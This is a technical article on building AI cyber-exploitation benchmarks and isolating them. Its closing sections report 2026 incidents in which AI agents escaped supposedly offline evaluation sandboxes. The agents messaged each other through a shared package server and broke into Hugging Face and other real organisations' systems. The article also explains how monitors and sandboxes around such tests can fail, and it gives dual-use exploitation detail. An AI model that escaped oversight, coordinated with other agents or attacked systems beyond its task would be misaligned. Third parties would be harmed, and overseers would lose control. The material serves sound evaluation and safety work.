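Android phones enforce a limit themselves by recording the oldest acceptable version in tamper-evident storage and blocking anything older from starting. The Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity* requires phone makers to include this rollback protection. The limit doesn't necessarily rise with every update. Android Authority's *Pixel 10 series may lock you out of downgrades* reports that Google first used it to keep Pixel 6 owners from returning to Android 12, and that a Pixel update in May 2025 raised it again. Its main claim, that the Pixel 10 would get a similar update, comes from a leak. A tester can often go back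 several versions on an Android phone, but should check whether an update raises the limit before installing it.

Rollback protection is also a defence that a test may be measuring. Without it, an attacker who controlled the kernel until the next restart could install an older version with a known flaw, then use that flaw to take permanent control. Removing rollback protection to make resets easier therefore makes it easier for the model to keep control after a restart.

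### What unlocking a phone changes

The bootloader is the program that starts a phone's operating system. On many Android phones, the owner can unlock it and install any system. To unlock it, the tester sends a command from a computer and confirms it with the phone's buttons, and the phone deletes all personal data. From then on, the phone shows a warning at every startup, and the bootloader passes its unlocked status to Android.

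| State of the phone | Software that the startup check accepts | State reported to Android |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, with the maker's key | The maker's | Green |
| Locked, with the tester's own key | Software that the tester has signed | Yellow |
| Unlocked | Any | Orange |

Unlocking mainly removes the guarantee that the phone is running approved software. If the tester installs the maker's official release, the app sandbox and the kernel's mitigations still work. An unlocked phone is therefore a reasonable target for an attack that goes from a web page to the kernel. Like a virtual iPhone, it is a poor target for testing whether the model can keep control after a restart. The model also can't attack some banking and payment apps, because they won't run on an unlocked phone.

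The tester can unlock a phone, install the chosen release and lock it again so that it reports the same state as a customer's phone. Locking requires button presses and erases the data, and a phone locked with software it can't verify may not start. If the phones in a rack stay unlocked, the tester can reinstall their systems over the cable without pressing any buttons, so the tester has to choose between convenient resets and realistic startup checks.

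### Apple's research iPhones and Android's development builds

Apple doesn't offer iPhone owners a similar way to unlock their phones. It lends approved researchers the Security Research Device, an iPhone whose chip Apple has permanently configured to accept special startup software. Apple says a researcher can install programs with the same permissions as parts of iOS, debug any process and load a modified kernel. According to Apple's instructions, quoted by 9to5Mac, the phone's other security policies remain enabled. In a rack, the controller must make sure the phone is charging before it restarts, or the phone will enter recovery mode.

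Apple has run the programme since 2020, according to SecurityWeek, and applications for 2026 closed on 31 October 2025. For that round, applicants had to be adults living in an eligible country, have a record of finding security flaws in modern operating systems, and not have worked for Apple in the previous 12 months. Organisations could apply if they named everyone who needed access. Apple provides only a limited number of phones each year.

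Apple lends participants the phone for 12 months, and the loan is renewable. The phone must stay on the participant's premises, and only people whom Apple has authorised may use it. Apple's conditions don't mention AI models, so a developer would need to ask whether an authorised researcher may let a model operate the phone. Participants must promptly report any vulnerability that they used the phone to find, test or confirm, so an AI developer could not keep such a zero-day secret for use as a future test task.

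A research iPhone would be a good instrumented copy for a model to develop its exploit on. The tester should grade the exploit on an ordinary iPhone, because a research iPhone accepts programs and permissions that an ordinary one does not.

Android's development builds are much easier to get. Android has three build variants: "user", which customers receive; "userdebug", which is similar but lets a connected computer obtain administrator access; and "eng", which adds more debugging tools. Anybody can download the source code, mostly under a permissive licence, and compile it without applying to Google or promising to report what they find. They also need a phone whose maker and mobile operator allow unlocking, and the closed-source drivers for its chips, which have their own licence terms. Google made this harder for its own phones in 2025, when it left the Pixel configuration files out of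 the public Android 16 source.

On a userdebug build, a model with access to the debugging connection could become root with a single command, so the tester shouldn't grade exploits on this build either.

### FrontierCyber: real devices with no planted flaws

Irregular released FrontierCyber in June 2026, after six months of work. Its targets include physical phones and routers, databases such as PostgreSQL and Redis, programs that process images and video, browsers, and networks. Irregular doesn't plant vulnerabilities or tell the model where to look. Most targets run current software, so the model usually has to find a zero-day. Some run old versions with known vulnerabilities, and Irregular labels these separately because they test a different skill.

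Each challenge specifies a system, a goal and a starting position. The starting position includes the model's tools, information and budget of time or tokens (the units of text a model processes). On a phone, the model might start with an app that has no special permissions and have to copy a file from the Downloads folder. Other challenges start with a web page, a position on the phone's wireless network or just a text message. In one text-message challenge, a model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant. Few virtual phones could support that attempt, since it requires a mobile connection and the phone maker's own services.

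The model passes if it obtains a hidden flag or makes the required change on the device. Irregular also gives credit for partial progress, some of which it detects with planted markers.

Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge is, because nobody knows which vulnerability will solve it. It rates each one Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. For software, it considers factors such as the programming language, how closely other researchers have examined the code, how often they have found flaws, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the mitigations are.

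For a phone or router, Irregular starts with the most similar piece of software that it can score in this way. This is a browser if the attack starts with a link, an app if it starts with code running in an app, and the relevant part of the operating system if it starts over Wi-Fi. Irregular then multiplies the software's score by separate factors for the route of attack, the goal and the device's setup, but it hasn't published these factors. The method could easily miss a weakness specific to the phone. In the voice assistant attempt, for example, the model was looking for a route that messaging software on its own would not contain.

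Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, the first published score for an OpenAI model. By the time Irregular tested Astra, the set had grown to 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 of these and Sol solved 34.

| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
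| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

Astra was clearly better than Sol, but the difficulty bands don't seem to match how hard the challenges were for either model. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than the Medium ones. Perhaps the qualities that make code hard for human researchers are less of a problem for models. Irregular says it revises its difficulty estimates after seeing how models perform, but it hasn't published revised bands. It also hasn't published separate results for phones, so outsiders can't check whether the software stand-ins predicted the phones' difficulty any better.

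The zero in the Elite row is weak evidence, because OpenAI reports only seven Elite challenges. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time.

Sol's rise from 19 to 34 doesn't show that the model improved, because Irregular added 29 challenges and some of the old ones may have become easier as vulnerabilities became public. Irregular warns against comparing runs from different dates, even on the same version snapshot. For example, when Irregular asked Sol to escape from a sandboxed program runtime, Sol noticed that the runtime's developers had added a fix to their source code 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version didn't have the fix yet. Sol obtained the flag five hours after the developers added the fix and four days before they released the repaired version. An attacker could do the same, so the success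 is realistic, but a model tested the day before would not have had that clue.

The phone results Irregular has described are serious but fall short of full control. Sol found a flaw that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files on several current phone models from one major maker, with the latest security updates installed. Astra found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to also change or delete them. Irregular says that Astra studied the relevant system components and tried the attack on its own apps' data before using it on the target message. In June, Irregular also reported that an unnamed AI model had combined several vulnerabilities to reach private information on a phone.

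In the Sol and Astra cases, an app bypassed the phone's permission rules. Irregular doesn't report that either model took over a phone's kernel or went from a web page to control of the device. Memory tagging usually doesn't protect against mistakes in permission rules, so these results don't show whether the models could defeat the newest hardware defences.

### Irregular's and OpenAI's findings on hardened targets

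Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's system card for Astra repeats this finding but also reports that Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and took over a hardened operating system. The two sets of tests differed in almost every respect.

| | Irregular | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 226 challenges on software and devices | At least one browser and one operating system |
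| Meaning of "hardened" | "Fully hardened" not defined | Official stable release of the browser; a "hardened configuration" of the operating system, not described |
| Browser sandbox | Off in the only browser exploit described | On |
| Source code | Varied by challenge | Supplied |
| Internet access | None | Web access |
| Budget | Fixed for each challenge, size not published | Up to 64 subagents; 41 hours in total for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system |
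| Experts | Reviewed results | Supervised, checked results and asked Astra to adapt the browser exploit |

Both companies could be right. Irregular described what it saw in its own tests and didn't claim that Astra was incapable of more. The time limit alone might explain the difference for browsers, because Astra needed 29 hours to complete its first browser chain for OpenAI and would have failed on the same target with a one-day limit. Source code and web access probably also helped. OpenAI's experts gave no technical advice, so their involvement seems a less likely explanation.

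The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular described the phone in the text-message case as modern and up to date, and Astra did carry out the attack on it. Either Irregular doesn't consider such a phone fully hardened, or it doesn't count changing text messages as a successful attack on the phone as a whole. Either way, its standard requires more than a current device with the latest updates, and OpenAI's operating system might not have met it.

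The choice of which results to report could matter too. Irregular reported a score for a fixed set of challenges, including the failures, whereas OpenAI described two successes without giving a failure rate.

Irregular hasn't said whether it tested Astra on a desktop operating system's kernel or on a complete browser with its sandbox enabled. It also hasn't said whether its fully hardened targets were the seven Elite challenges. For now, the evidence that Astra can defeat hardened targets comes from OpenAI's staff. Irregular, the outside firm whose results OpenAI published, did not see Astra defeat any. To help settle whether it can, Irregular could run Astra on OpenAI's two targets within FrontierCyber's limits, and OpenAI could give Astra 64 subagents and 41 hours on the Elite challenges.

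## Keeping builds current and results comparable

Realistic targets change with every software update, but two models' scores are comparable only if both models attacked the same version of a target. For example, if Irregular and OpenAI wanted to test Astra on each other's targets, each company would need the exact versions the other had used, because developers may since have fixed the flaws that Astra exploited.

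A tester can use an old build that still has a known bug, a current build with one fix removed, or an unmodified current build.

| | Old build with a known bug | Current build with one fix removed | Untouched current build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences present | Those of its time, if the tester leaves them on | Today's, if the tester matches the maker's build settings | Today's, as users have them |
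| What a success measures | Exploiting a known flaw | Exploiting a known flaw despite today's defences | Finding a flaw and exploiting it |
| Could training data contain the answer? | Yes, sometimes with a complete exploit | In part: the flaw, and perhaps an exploit for an older version | Not if the flaw is still unknown |
| What a failure means | The model fell short, if a working exploit for that build exists; otherwise unclear | Unclear, because today's defences may make the flaw unexploitable | Little, because the model may have found no flaw to exploit |

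### An old build with a known bug

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both use old builds, so the tester knows the flaw is there, can tell the model about it, and can give the same task to another model a year later.

An old build also contains flaws that the tester did not choose. With ExploitGym's switchable defences off, GPT-5.5 obtained the flag on 210 tasks, but on 90 of them it exploited a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview did this on 69 of its 226. Wang and colleagues read through the attempts and found that the models had usually come across an easier flaw near the intended one. Less often, a model concluded that the intended flaw was unexploitable and searched the rest of the program. In most of these cases, the models therefore seem to have discovered the other flaw themselves, but the team notes that models may also use memorised flaws in old versions, as Astra did in ExploitBench.

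Training data can also help a model exploit the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley instruct each model to ignore anything it thinks it knows about a vulnerability, but an instruction can't remove that knowledge. They saw models use familiar exploitation techniques, much as a human researcher would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. Using only flaws that became public after a model's training ended is a better safeguard, but it stops working for later models with newer training data.

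Failures are easiest to interpret when somebody has already exploited the same build. Models solved 239 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once across all of Wang and colleagues' runs, including the six-hour ones. A model that fails one of those tasks has missed an exploit known to be possible, at least with the defences off. Nobody knows whether many of the other 659 can be exploited. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging a flaw unexploitable, and on an unsolved task they may have been right.

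A reference exploit for every task would resolve this, but publishing the exploits would let future models learn them. Wang and colleagues point out that the lack of complete solutions at least limits contamination. A tester could avoid both problems by writing reference exploits and keeping them private, but this would take a lot of expert time.

### A current build with one fix removed

Suppose V8's developers fixed a flaw 18 months ago. A tester takes today's source code, reverses that fix and compiles the result. The model then faces a known flaw behind today's defences. The developers have already fixed the other old flaws it might remember, so Astra's shortcut in ExploitBench would not have worked here.

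Neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench uses this design, which takes more work than checking out an old version. Later code may depend on the fix, so reversing it can break the program or create a flaw that never existed. The tester should confirm that the original proof of concept triggers the flaw in the altered build and does nothing in the unaltered one. Even then, the flaw may behave differently than it did originally because the surrounding code has changed.

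The tester also needs the source code, which rules out most of iOS and Windows. A privately compiled version of Chrome or Android may lack some of the release's mitigations, as OpenAI's browser target did.

An exploit that worked on the old build doesn't prove that the task is possible on the new one, because a newer defence may have blocked the only route. If every model fails, the flaw may have become unexploitable, in which case the failures would show that the defence works but wouldn't measure the models' ability. A tester who also has the old build can run each model on both. If a model exploits the flaw in the old build but fails in the new one, something that changed in between probably stopped it, although the tester needs several attempts on each build to rule out luck.

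### An untouched current build

OpenAI's second browser test and most of FrontierCyber use the software as users receive it. A success against this software is the most convincing of the three, because the model has found a flaw the maker missed and got past the defences that protect real users.

The test is also hard to repeat. A responsible tester reports the flaw and the maker fixes it, so the next model tested on the current build has to find a different one. If that model fails, it may be weaker than the first, or the first may have already found the easiest flaw. Irregular partly addresses this by looking at results across its whole set of challenges. This reduces the effect of bad luck on a single target, but helps less if easy flaws are steadily disappearing from all the targets.

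### How ExploitBench freezes its environments

Keeping an old build takes more than recording its version number. A tester normally creates a container from a list of instructions: start from a basic Linux system, install some packages, download the source code and compile it. These steps fetch files from the internet, and the same instructions may fetch different files next year.

Lee and Brumley fix what each step fetches:

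1. **The base system.** A name such as "Debian 12" refers to whatever image its maintainers have most recently published under that name. Lee and Brumley identify the image by its digest, a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. If anyone changes the image, its digest changes too, so the build can't pick up the new one by accident.
2. **The packages.** Debian's installer normally downloads the latest versions on offer. Lee and Brumley point it at an archive that keeps dated copies of Debian's packages, and always request the same date.
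3. **The engine and its dependencies.** V8's source includes a file, DEPS, that lists the other code it needs. Google's scripts for downloading and building V8 also change over time. Lee and Brumley hold the source, the scripts and everything in DEPS at the date of the original experiment.

Without these steps, the build may fail because a package has disappeared or a newer compiler rejects the old code. That wastes time, but a build that succeeds and behaves differently is worse because the tester may not notice. A newer compiler or system library can change where objects lie in memory, so a flaw that used to overwrite something useful to an attacker now overwrites something harmless. Lee and Brumley warn that, for this reason, an exploit that works today may not work tomorrow. A model tested on the later build would get a lower score, and the tester might conclude that it was worse at exploitation.

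According to Lee and Brumley, the environments in two earlier collections, ARVO and CyberGym, were hard to rebuild faithfully as dependencies changed, and CyberGym's dependencies were unpinned. ARVO, from 2024, contains more than 5,000 vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, Google's bug-finding service for open-source software, and includes a system for recompiling old versions. CyberGym, which tests models on reproducing 1,507 vulnerabilities, took its environments from ARVO.

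Lee and Brumley were describing rival benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CyberGym, report similar problems. When they recompiled CyberGym's programs for ExploitGym, they had to deal with missing dependencies, incompatible compilers and leftover files from earlier builds. Lee and Brumley say that ExploitGym still downloads current packages when someone builds it. The models being tested can also install current Ubuntu and Python packages during a test, so a model tested later may have better tools.

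Lee and Brumley call their environments "bit-identical", which would mean that a rebuild reproduces every byte. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that a rebuild will use the same dependencies to the nearest day. Compiling the same code twice can still produce slightly different files. Testers can check whether a rebuilt target is identical to the original by comparing their hashes.

Pinning also covers only what is inside the container, so the host's kernel and processor can still affect timing and memory placement. The tester should record the kernel and processor used, and ideally run all the AI models on the same type of machine.

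### FrontierCyber's version snapshots

Irregular wants current targets and comparable scores, so it saves a version snapshot of FrontierCyber for each evaluation. The snapshot specifies the challenges, the version and setup of every target, the goals, the models' starting conditions, the checks, the scoring rules and the date. A target can be the latest build on that date or an older build that Irregular chose for an n-day challenge.

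The date of a test matters even when the version snapshot stays the same. Suppose that in June a model has to break into a database with a flaw that nobody has reported. In July a researcher reports the flaw, and the database's developers publish a fix. In September a second model attacks the same June build. It can succeed by exploiting the published flaw, which the first model had to discover, so the discovery task has become an n-day task.

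Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version snapshot and at the same time. This rule is sensible because testers often can't be sure what information has reached a model, but it is sometimes stricter than necessary. News of the flaw can help the second model only if it reaches that model through its training data, the web or material in the test, such as a source repository with recent changes. A model that finished training in May and works offline from the June files would gain nothing from the July report.

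Even when two models are tested on the same day, the one trained more recently can have an advantage. If one finished training in January and the other in August, only the second model's training data could include a flaw published in July. That helps the second model on a pinned build that still contains the flaw, but not on the latest build, where the developers have normally fixed it.

A frozen target tends to get easier as people publish its flaws and new techniques for exploiting them, so a rising score may partly reflect public knowledge. A target that the tester keeps updating may get harder as its developers fix flaws and add defences, though new code can also bring new flaws. A flat score on an updated target may therefore hide real improvement. The safest way to measure progress is to rerun the older model alongside each new one, with both on the current version snapshot. This roughly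 doubles the number of runs and works only while the older model remains available.

### How many releases a six-month project misses

Irregular spent six months building FrontierCyber before releasing it in June 2026. Chrome's developers had published a new version every four weeks since 2021, so six or seven came out during that work. Mason and Ravichandran announced in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (2026) that the interval would halve. On 8 September, they confirmed in *Fresher features, faster fixes* (2026) that the change had taken effect that day with Chrome 153. The kernel intervals below come from the Linux project's *Active kernel releases*.

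| Software | Usual interval | Releases in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, new versions | Two weeks | 13 |
| Chrome, security updates | One week | About 26, some of which may coincide with new versions |
| Chrome Extended Stable, for organisations that need more time | Eight weeks | Three |
| Linux, new mainline versions | Nine to ten weeks | Two or three |
| Linux, stable updates | Usually one week | About 26 |

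Phone releases are harder to count. Google has long published Android security bulletins monthly, but each phone maker decides when to pass the fixes on. Apple usually releases a major version of iOS every September and smaller updates at irregular intervals. A six-month project would miss at most one major iOS version and probably several smaller updates.

Chrome's security updates may become even more frequent. TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Google was testing two updates a week in August, after fixing 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150 combined. At that rate, a six-month project that kept the same build throughout would miss about 52 updates.

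Even two updates can make a large difference to a target. Google listed 37 security fixes in one update to Chrome 155 and ten in the next, and each update fixed three flaws in V8. A tester who froze Chrome just before the first update would have had a target with up to 47 flaws that soon became public. Any of the six V8 flaws might have given a model an easier route than the one the tester intended.

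Falling behind on releases does not matter much for a test built around an old bug. For a test of current software, the tester should choose the version last, because most of the six months goes into work that doesn't depend on it, such as building resets, network controls and checks. If the tester can install a new build and repeat the checks within a day, they can test the model on a release from that week. A build with one fix removed needs more upkeep, because the tester has to remove the fix again from each new version.

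Slower release channels are a reasonable compromise. Google ships security fixes to Chrome's Extended Stable channel between its eight-weekly versions, and Linux's maintainers copy important fixes into "longterm" kernels for years. A target on either changes less between tests and still matches what some organisations run. Testers do need to check when support ends. The maintainers expect to stop supporting Linux 5.10 and 5.15 in December 2026, so a six-month project that started on either kernel that autumn would end on an unsupported one.

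### From the test build to deployed systems

Lee and Brumley caution against treating an ExploitBench score as the success rate of attacks on deployed systems, where an exploit may fail because the version or memory state differs from the test machine's.

Version matters because an exploit often contains numbers that are correct for only one build, such as the distance between two functions or the position of a value inside an object. Recompiling the program after an unrelated change can alter these numbers. The state of memory also depends on what the program has been doing, so a browser in use all morning, with 30 tabs and several extensions, has its objects arranged differently from an engine that started a second ago. ExploitBench's grading rounds all use the same build and a newly started engine.

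How much a version change limits an attacker depends partly on the model. Astra took 12 hours to adapt its browser chain to the official release, so a version change may only delay a model that strong. It also matters less to an attacker who knows exactly what one victim runs and can prepare for it.

A tester could measure this directly by running a finished exploit, unchanged, on several neighbouring versions and on a machine that has been in use for a while. The tester could then give the model a fixed time to repair whatever failed. The neighbouring versions must still contain the flaw, so they should predate the fix or have the fix removed.

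The age of the build also affects how many people a result applies to. Google rolls out each Chrome update over days or weeks. While it was updating most users to Chrome 155, it was already sending 156 to a small share of them, and Extended Stable was still on 152. Google may restrict access to a bug's details until most users have the fix, but the fix itself can appear earlier in Chrome's public source code, where an attacker can study it. Mason and Ravichandran give shortening the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users as one reason for the faster schedule.

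An n-day test on a two-week-old build resembles an attack that many people are exposed to, while one on a two-year-old build applies to very few Chrome users. OpenAI's September test of Astra was close to the first kind, because it used V8 flaws from June to August 2026. On Android, an older build stays realistic for longer because some phones get updates months late or not at all.

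## Resetting and isolating the target

Whichever build a tester chooses, the model will probably break it many times before an exploit works. Sometimes the target keeps running with damaged memory and crashes during the next attempt, so that attempt looks like the cause. A failed attempt may also leave files behind or use up memory. If one attempt briefly gains administrator rights and installs a program that keeps them, the next attempt can use that program without exploiting anything. A single task may therefore need dozens of resets.

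### Ways to reset a target

The faster methods generally restore less. The times below are rough because they depend heavily on the size of the target.

| Reset | What it restores | What can survive | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the process | The program's own memory | Files, other programs, damage to the kernel | Under a second for d8, a few seconds for a browser |
| Recreate the container | The container's files and processes | Damage to the host's kernel | About a second |
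| Restore a virtual machine snapshot | Memory, disk and virtual hardware | Changes on other machines | Under a second for a small machine, longer for a large one |
| Boot a virtual machine from a clean disk | The same, with a newly started kernel | Changes on other machines | Under a second for a minimal Linux system, a minute or more for some desktops |
| Reinstall a phone | System software and user data | Changes on other machines | Several minutes or more |

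Restarting the process is usually enough to reset d8, because most failed exploits damage only the engine's own memory. For a kernel target, the tester needs to at least restore a virtual machine snapshot or reboot.

Snapshots may save little time on small Linux targets. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) measured 50 milliseconds to restore a small virtual machine and another 182 for it to answer its first request, mostly because the machine had to fetch its saved memory from disk. Holmes, Waterman and Williams (2022), in *KASLR in the age of MicroVMs*, booted a kernel with Ubuntu's settings in about 170 milliseconds. Their figure leaves out the time to start most programs, and the two teams used different computers, but a tester with a minimal Linux target can probably boot it every time. Snapshots save much more time on a Windows desktop or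 a virtual phone, which may take a minute to start.

### How reset time changes a score

Suppose a model has written an exploit that works on 2% of starts and crashes the target on the rest. The model will need 50 starts on average, which takes about eight minutes if each start, including the reset, takes 10 seconds, or about 4.2 hours if each takes five minutes. It will need more than 50 starts about 36% of the time.

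Suppose the test has a two-hour limit, like ExploitGym's, and the model spends the first hour writing the exploit. The table shows the model's chance of at least one success in the remaining hour.

| Time per start | Starts in an hour | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | 99.9% |
| 1 minute | 60 | 70% |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 22% |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 6% |

The exploit is identical in each row, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the equipment. A tester who moved the task from a virtual phone to a physical one might see the success rate drop sharply and wrongly conclude that the phone's hardware had stopped the attack. The true effect would be even larger, because the model also needs resets while writing the exploit, and slow resets leave time for fewer experiments.

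Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of ExploitGym's tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. They don't say how much of their time the models spent waiting for targets.

A tester can stop the clock during resets and limit the number of starts instead. Running several copies of the target in parallel also helps, though for phones this means buying more devices. At a minimum, the tester should publish the reset time with the score.

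### Restored snapshots repeat their random addresses

A snapshot saves everything in memory, including the addresses that ASLR and KASLR have already chosen, so the same addresses come back each time the tester restores it. According to the 2021 study of serverless snapshots, machines cloned from one snapshot may share a memory layout, which can compromise ASLR.

Suppose an exploit needs the kernel's address in memory, and on its third attempt the model gets the address through an unreliable leak. On a real computer the address would change at the next boot, so the finished exploit would have to include the leak and would fail whenever the leak did. A restored snapshot keeps the same address, so the model can write it into the exploit and leave the leak out. The tester would record KASLR as switched on, although the model had to defeat it only once.

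Repeated addresses help less if the model is guessing. If the kernel could be at any of 500 addresses and rebooted before each try, the model would have a 63% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 500 tries. If each try started from the same snapshot instead, the model could rule out each wrong guess and would be certain to succeed by the 500th try.

Restoring the snapshot also restores the same arrangement of objects in memory, so an exploit tuned to that arrangement may work every time in the test but rarely elsewhere.

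Browser testers can mostly avoid the problem by taking the snapshot before they open the browser, since a program normally gets new addresses when it starts. This works only if the system's random number generator doesn't resume from its saved state and repeat the same values. AWS's *Working with snapshots* states that programs that use Linux's standard sources of randomness remain unpredictable after a restore on its service. Testers who use other software would need to check whether the same is true there.

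Kernel testers can't take a snapshot early enough for each attempt to get a new kernel address, because Linux picks the address at the beginning of startup. The simplest solution is to boot afresh for each attempt. ExploitGym uses a separate virtual machine for each connection, which also gives each connection a new address as long as the machine boots instead of resuming from a snapshot.

If booting takes too long, the tester can boot the target 50 times, save a snapshot after each boot and restore one at random. Holmes and colleagues mention a similar proposal for processes, in which the system keeps a pool of ready-made copies with different layouts. The tester should still run the finished exploit on newly booted machines before counting it as a success.

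Researchers have also worked on changing addresses while a system is running. *Adelie* (2022) does this for Linux kernel modules, which include many drivers. But using it would give the target a defence that ordinary Linux users don't have, so an AI that failed against the target might still succeed against their computers.

A fresh boot does not guarantee new kernel addresses either. Holmes and colleagues found that Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines, started quickly partly because it skipped the code that randomises the kernel's address. QEMU can start a kernel in the same way. The researchers moved the randomisation into Firecracker, which added only about two milliseconds to startup with Amazon's standard kernel settings, so speed is a poor reason to leave it out. A tester can check whether the addresses change by starting the target several times and comparing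 them.

Restoring a snapshot also repeats any secrets stored in it. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) discusses this problem for cloud services, where the secrets are cryptographic keys. In an exploitation test, if the tester places the flag before taking the snapshot, every restored target has the same flag, and a model that has seen it once can submit it again. The tester should create a new flag after each restore, and should also check network connections then. AWS warns that connections from before the snapshot may no longer work, so an otherwise working attack that relies on one could fail.

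### Separating runs, the grader and the internet

The systems around the target have to be harder to exploit than the target. If the host runs the same old kernel as the target, for example, a model that escapes from the virtual machine may already have a working exploit for the host. The host should have the latest fixes and run as little other software as possible.

Each run needs its own target, network and storage. A package server, cache or results folder that several runs share can connect them even if their targets are separate. If discoveries from one run can reach another, ten successes might come from a single discovery, and the tester is no longer measuring what a model can do in one attempt.

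The grader should run on a machine that neither the model nor the target can change. Wang and colleagues keep the model's workspace in one container and the target in another, and only the target's container holds the flag. The model can send its exploit to the target but has no ordinary access to the target's files.

The test environment also has to be cut off from the internet, except for the connection that carries commands from the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic's guidance for outside testers, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), allows that one connection by default and requires testers to keep its access keys outside the environment.

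### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during ExploitGym runs that were supposed to be offline. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that supposedly separate runs shared a software package server that had its own internet access, and that agents exchanged messages through the server. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. By 26 August it was slowly resuming some research with stronger isolation, and it now required monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI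 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were working on hacking puzzles in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that the environment had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.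 By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed internal and external cyber evaluations under new controls, but some of its high-risk training environments were still paused.

### What the incidents changed

A network check before the runs would probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's environment. It might not have protected OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox but did not know about the flaws the agents used. Monitoring was more important in that case. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this may be optimistic because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

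Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation. Before a set of runs, testers should also have the model itself try to escape the sandbox while offline and closely supervised, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Prompts should give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be false. A monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds and alert a person.

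Monitoring an exploitation test is difficult because the model is often supposed to escape from a sandbox. The monitor has to distinguish the target's sandbox from the one around the test, so it needs a precise description of what the model may attack. The monitor will still make mistakes. If it stops a legitimate attempt, the tester should record the run as incomplete, because counting it as a failure would understate the model's ability.

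Testers could use ordinary customers' safeguards, but these can change what the test measures. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions made its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The same setup might also make a model less persistent against the target it is allowed to attack. Content filters interfere even more, since OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 from doing the tasks at all.

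The incidents also provide a safety reason to avoid impossible tasks. Before July, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face incident. Agents with no way to solve their own task seem to have been much more likely to look for answers elsewhere. (OpenAI's models had found a correct answer to the other 700 at least once, far more than the 239 that Wang and colleagues counted. OpenAI's grader didn't check whether a model had used the intended vulnerability, however, so the 700 may include many exploits of easier flaws.)

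Anthropic tells testers to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. Testers can do this for an old vulnerability with a reference exploit, but usually not for a current browser or phone with no known flaw. Taken literally, the rule would exclude most of the zero-day tests that OpenAI's Critical threshold calls for.

A more practical precaution is to let the model stop and report that it has found no permitted solution. OpenAI is training its models to do this, and Anthropic has added a misconfigured puzzle with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. But letting the model stop may lower exploitation scores, because a model that gives up early, as Claude Opus 4.7 often did in ExploitGym, may miss exploits it could have written.

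### Realism that needs a connection

An attacker can search the web while writing an exploit. The tester can give the model saved documentation and source code instead of web access, but the model then misses anything published after the tester made the copy, such as the recent fix that helped GPT-5.6 Sol in one of Irregular's challenges. Access to a short list of approved websites is a riskier compromise, because the model may be able to post to those sites or attack them.

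Browsers and phones also contact their makers for updates, which may change the target halfway through a run. Blocking this contact keeps the version fixed but can remove defences that need a connection, such as Chrome's checks against Google's list of dangerous sites. Losing those checks probably matters little, since a page the model has just written wouldn't be on the list.

Cloud services are harder to replace. A phone's notifications, app store and voice assistant rely on servers that belong to other companies, and a model that attacks the phone through one of these services may also attack those servers. The tester can build imitations but has to alter the phone to trust them, and the real services may behave differently. Leaving the services out is safer but removes some routes a real attacker could use.

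In one of the incidents Anthropic reported, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. Testers can avoid this by using addresses that end in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.

For pre-release models that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with outside testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. In many cases the model can develop the exploit offline, and a person can then read the finished code and run it on a connected phone with the model switched off. The exploit can't adapt to unexpected events, and the tester still finds out whether it works on a phone with its normal services.

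## Checking that an exploit worked

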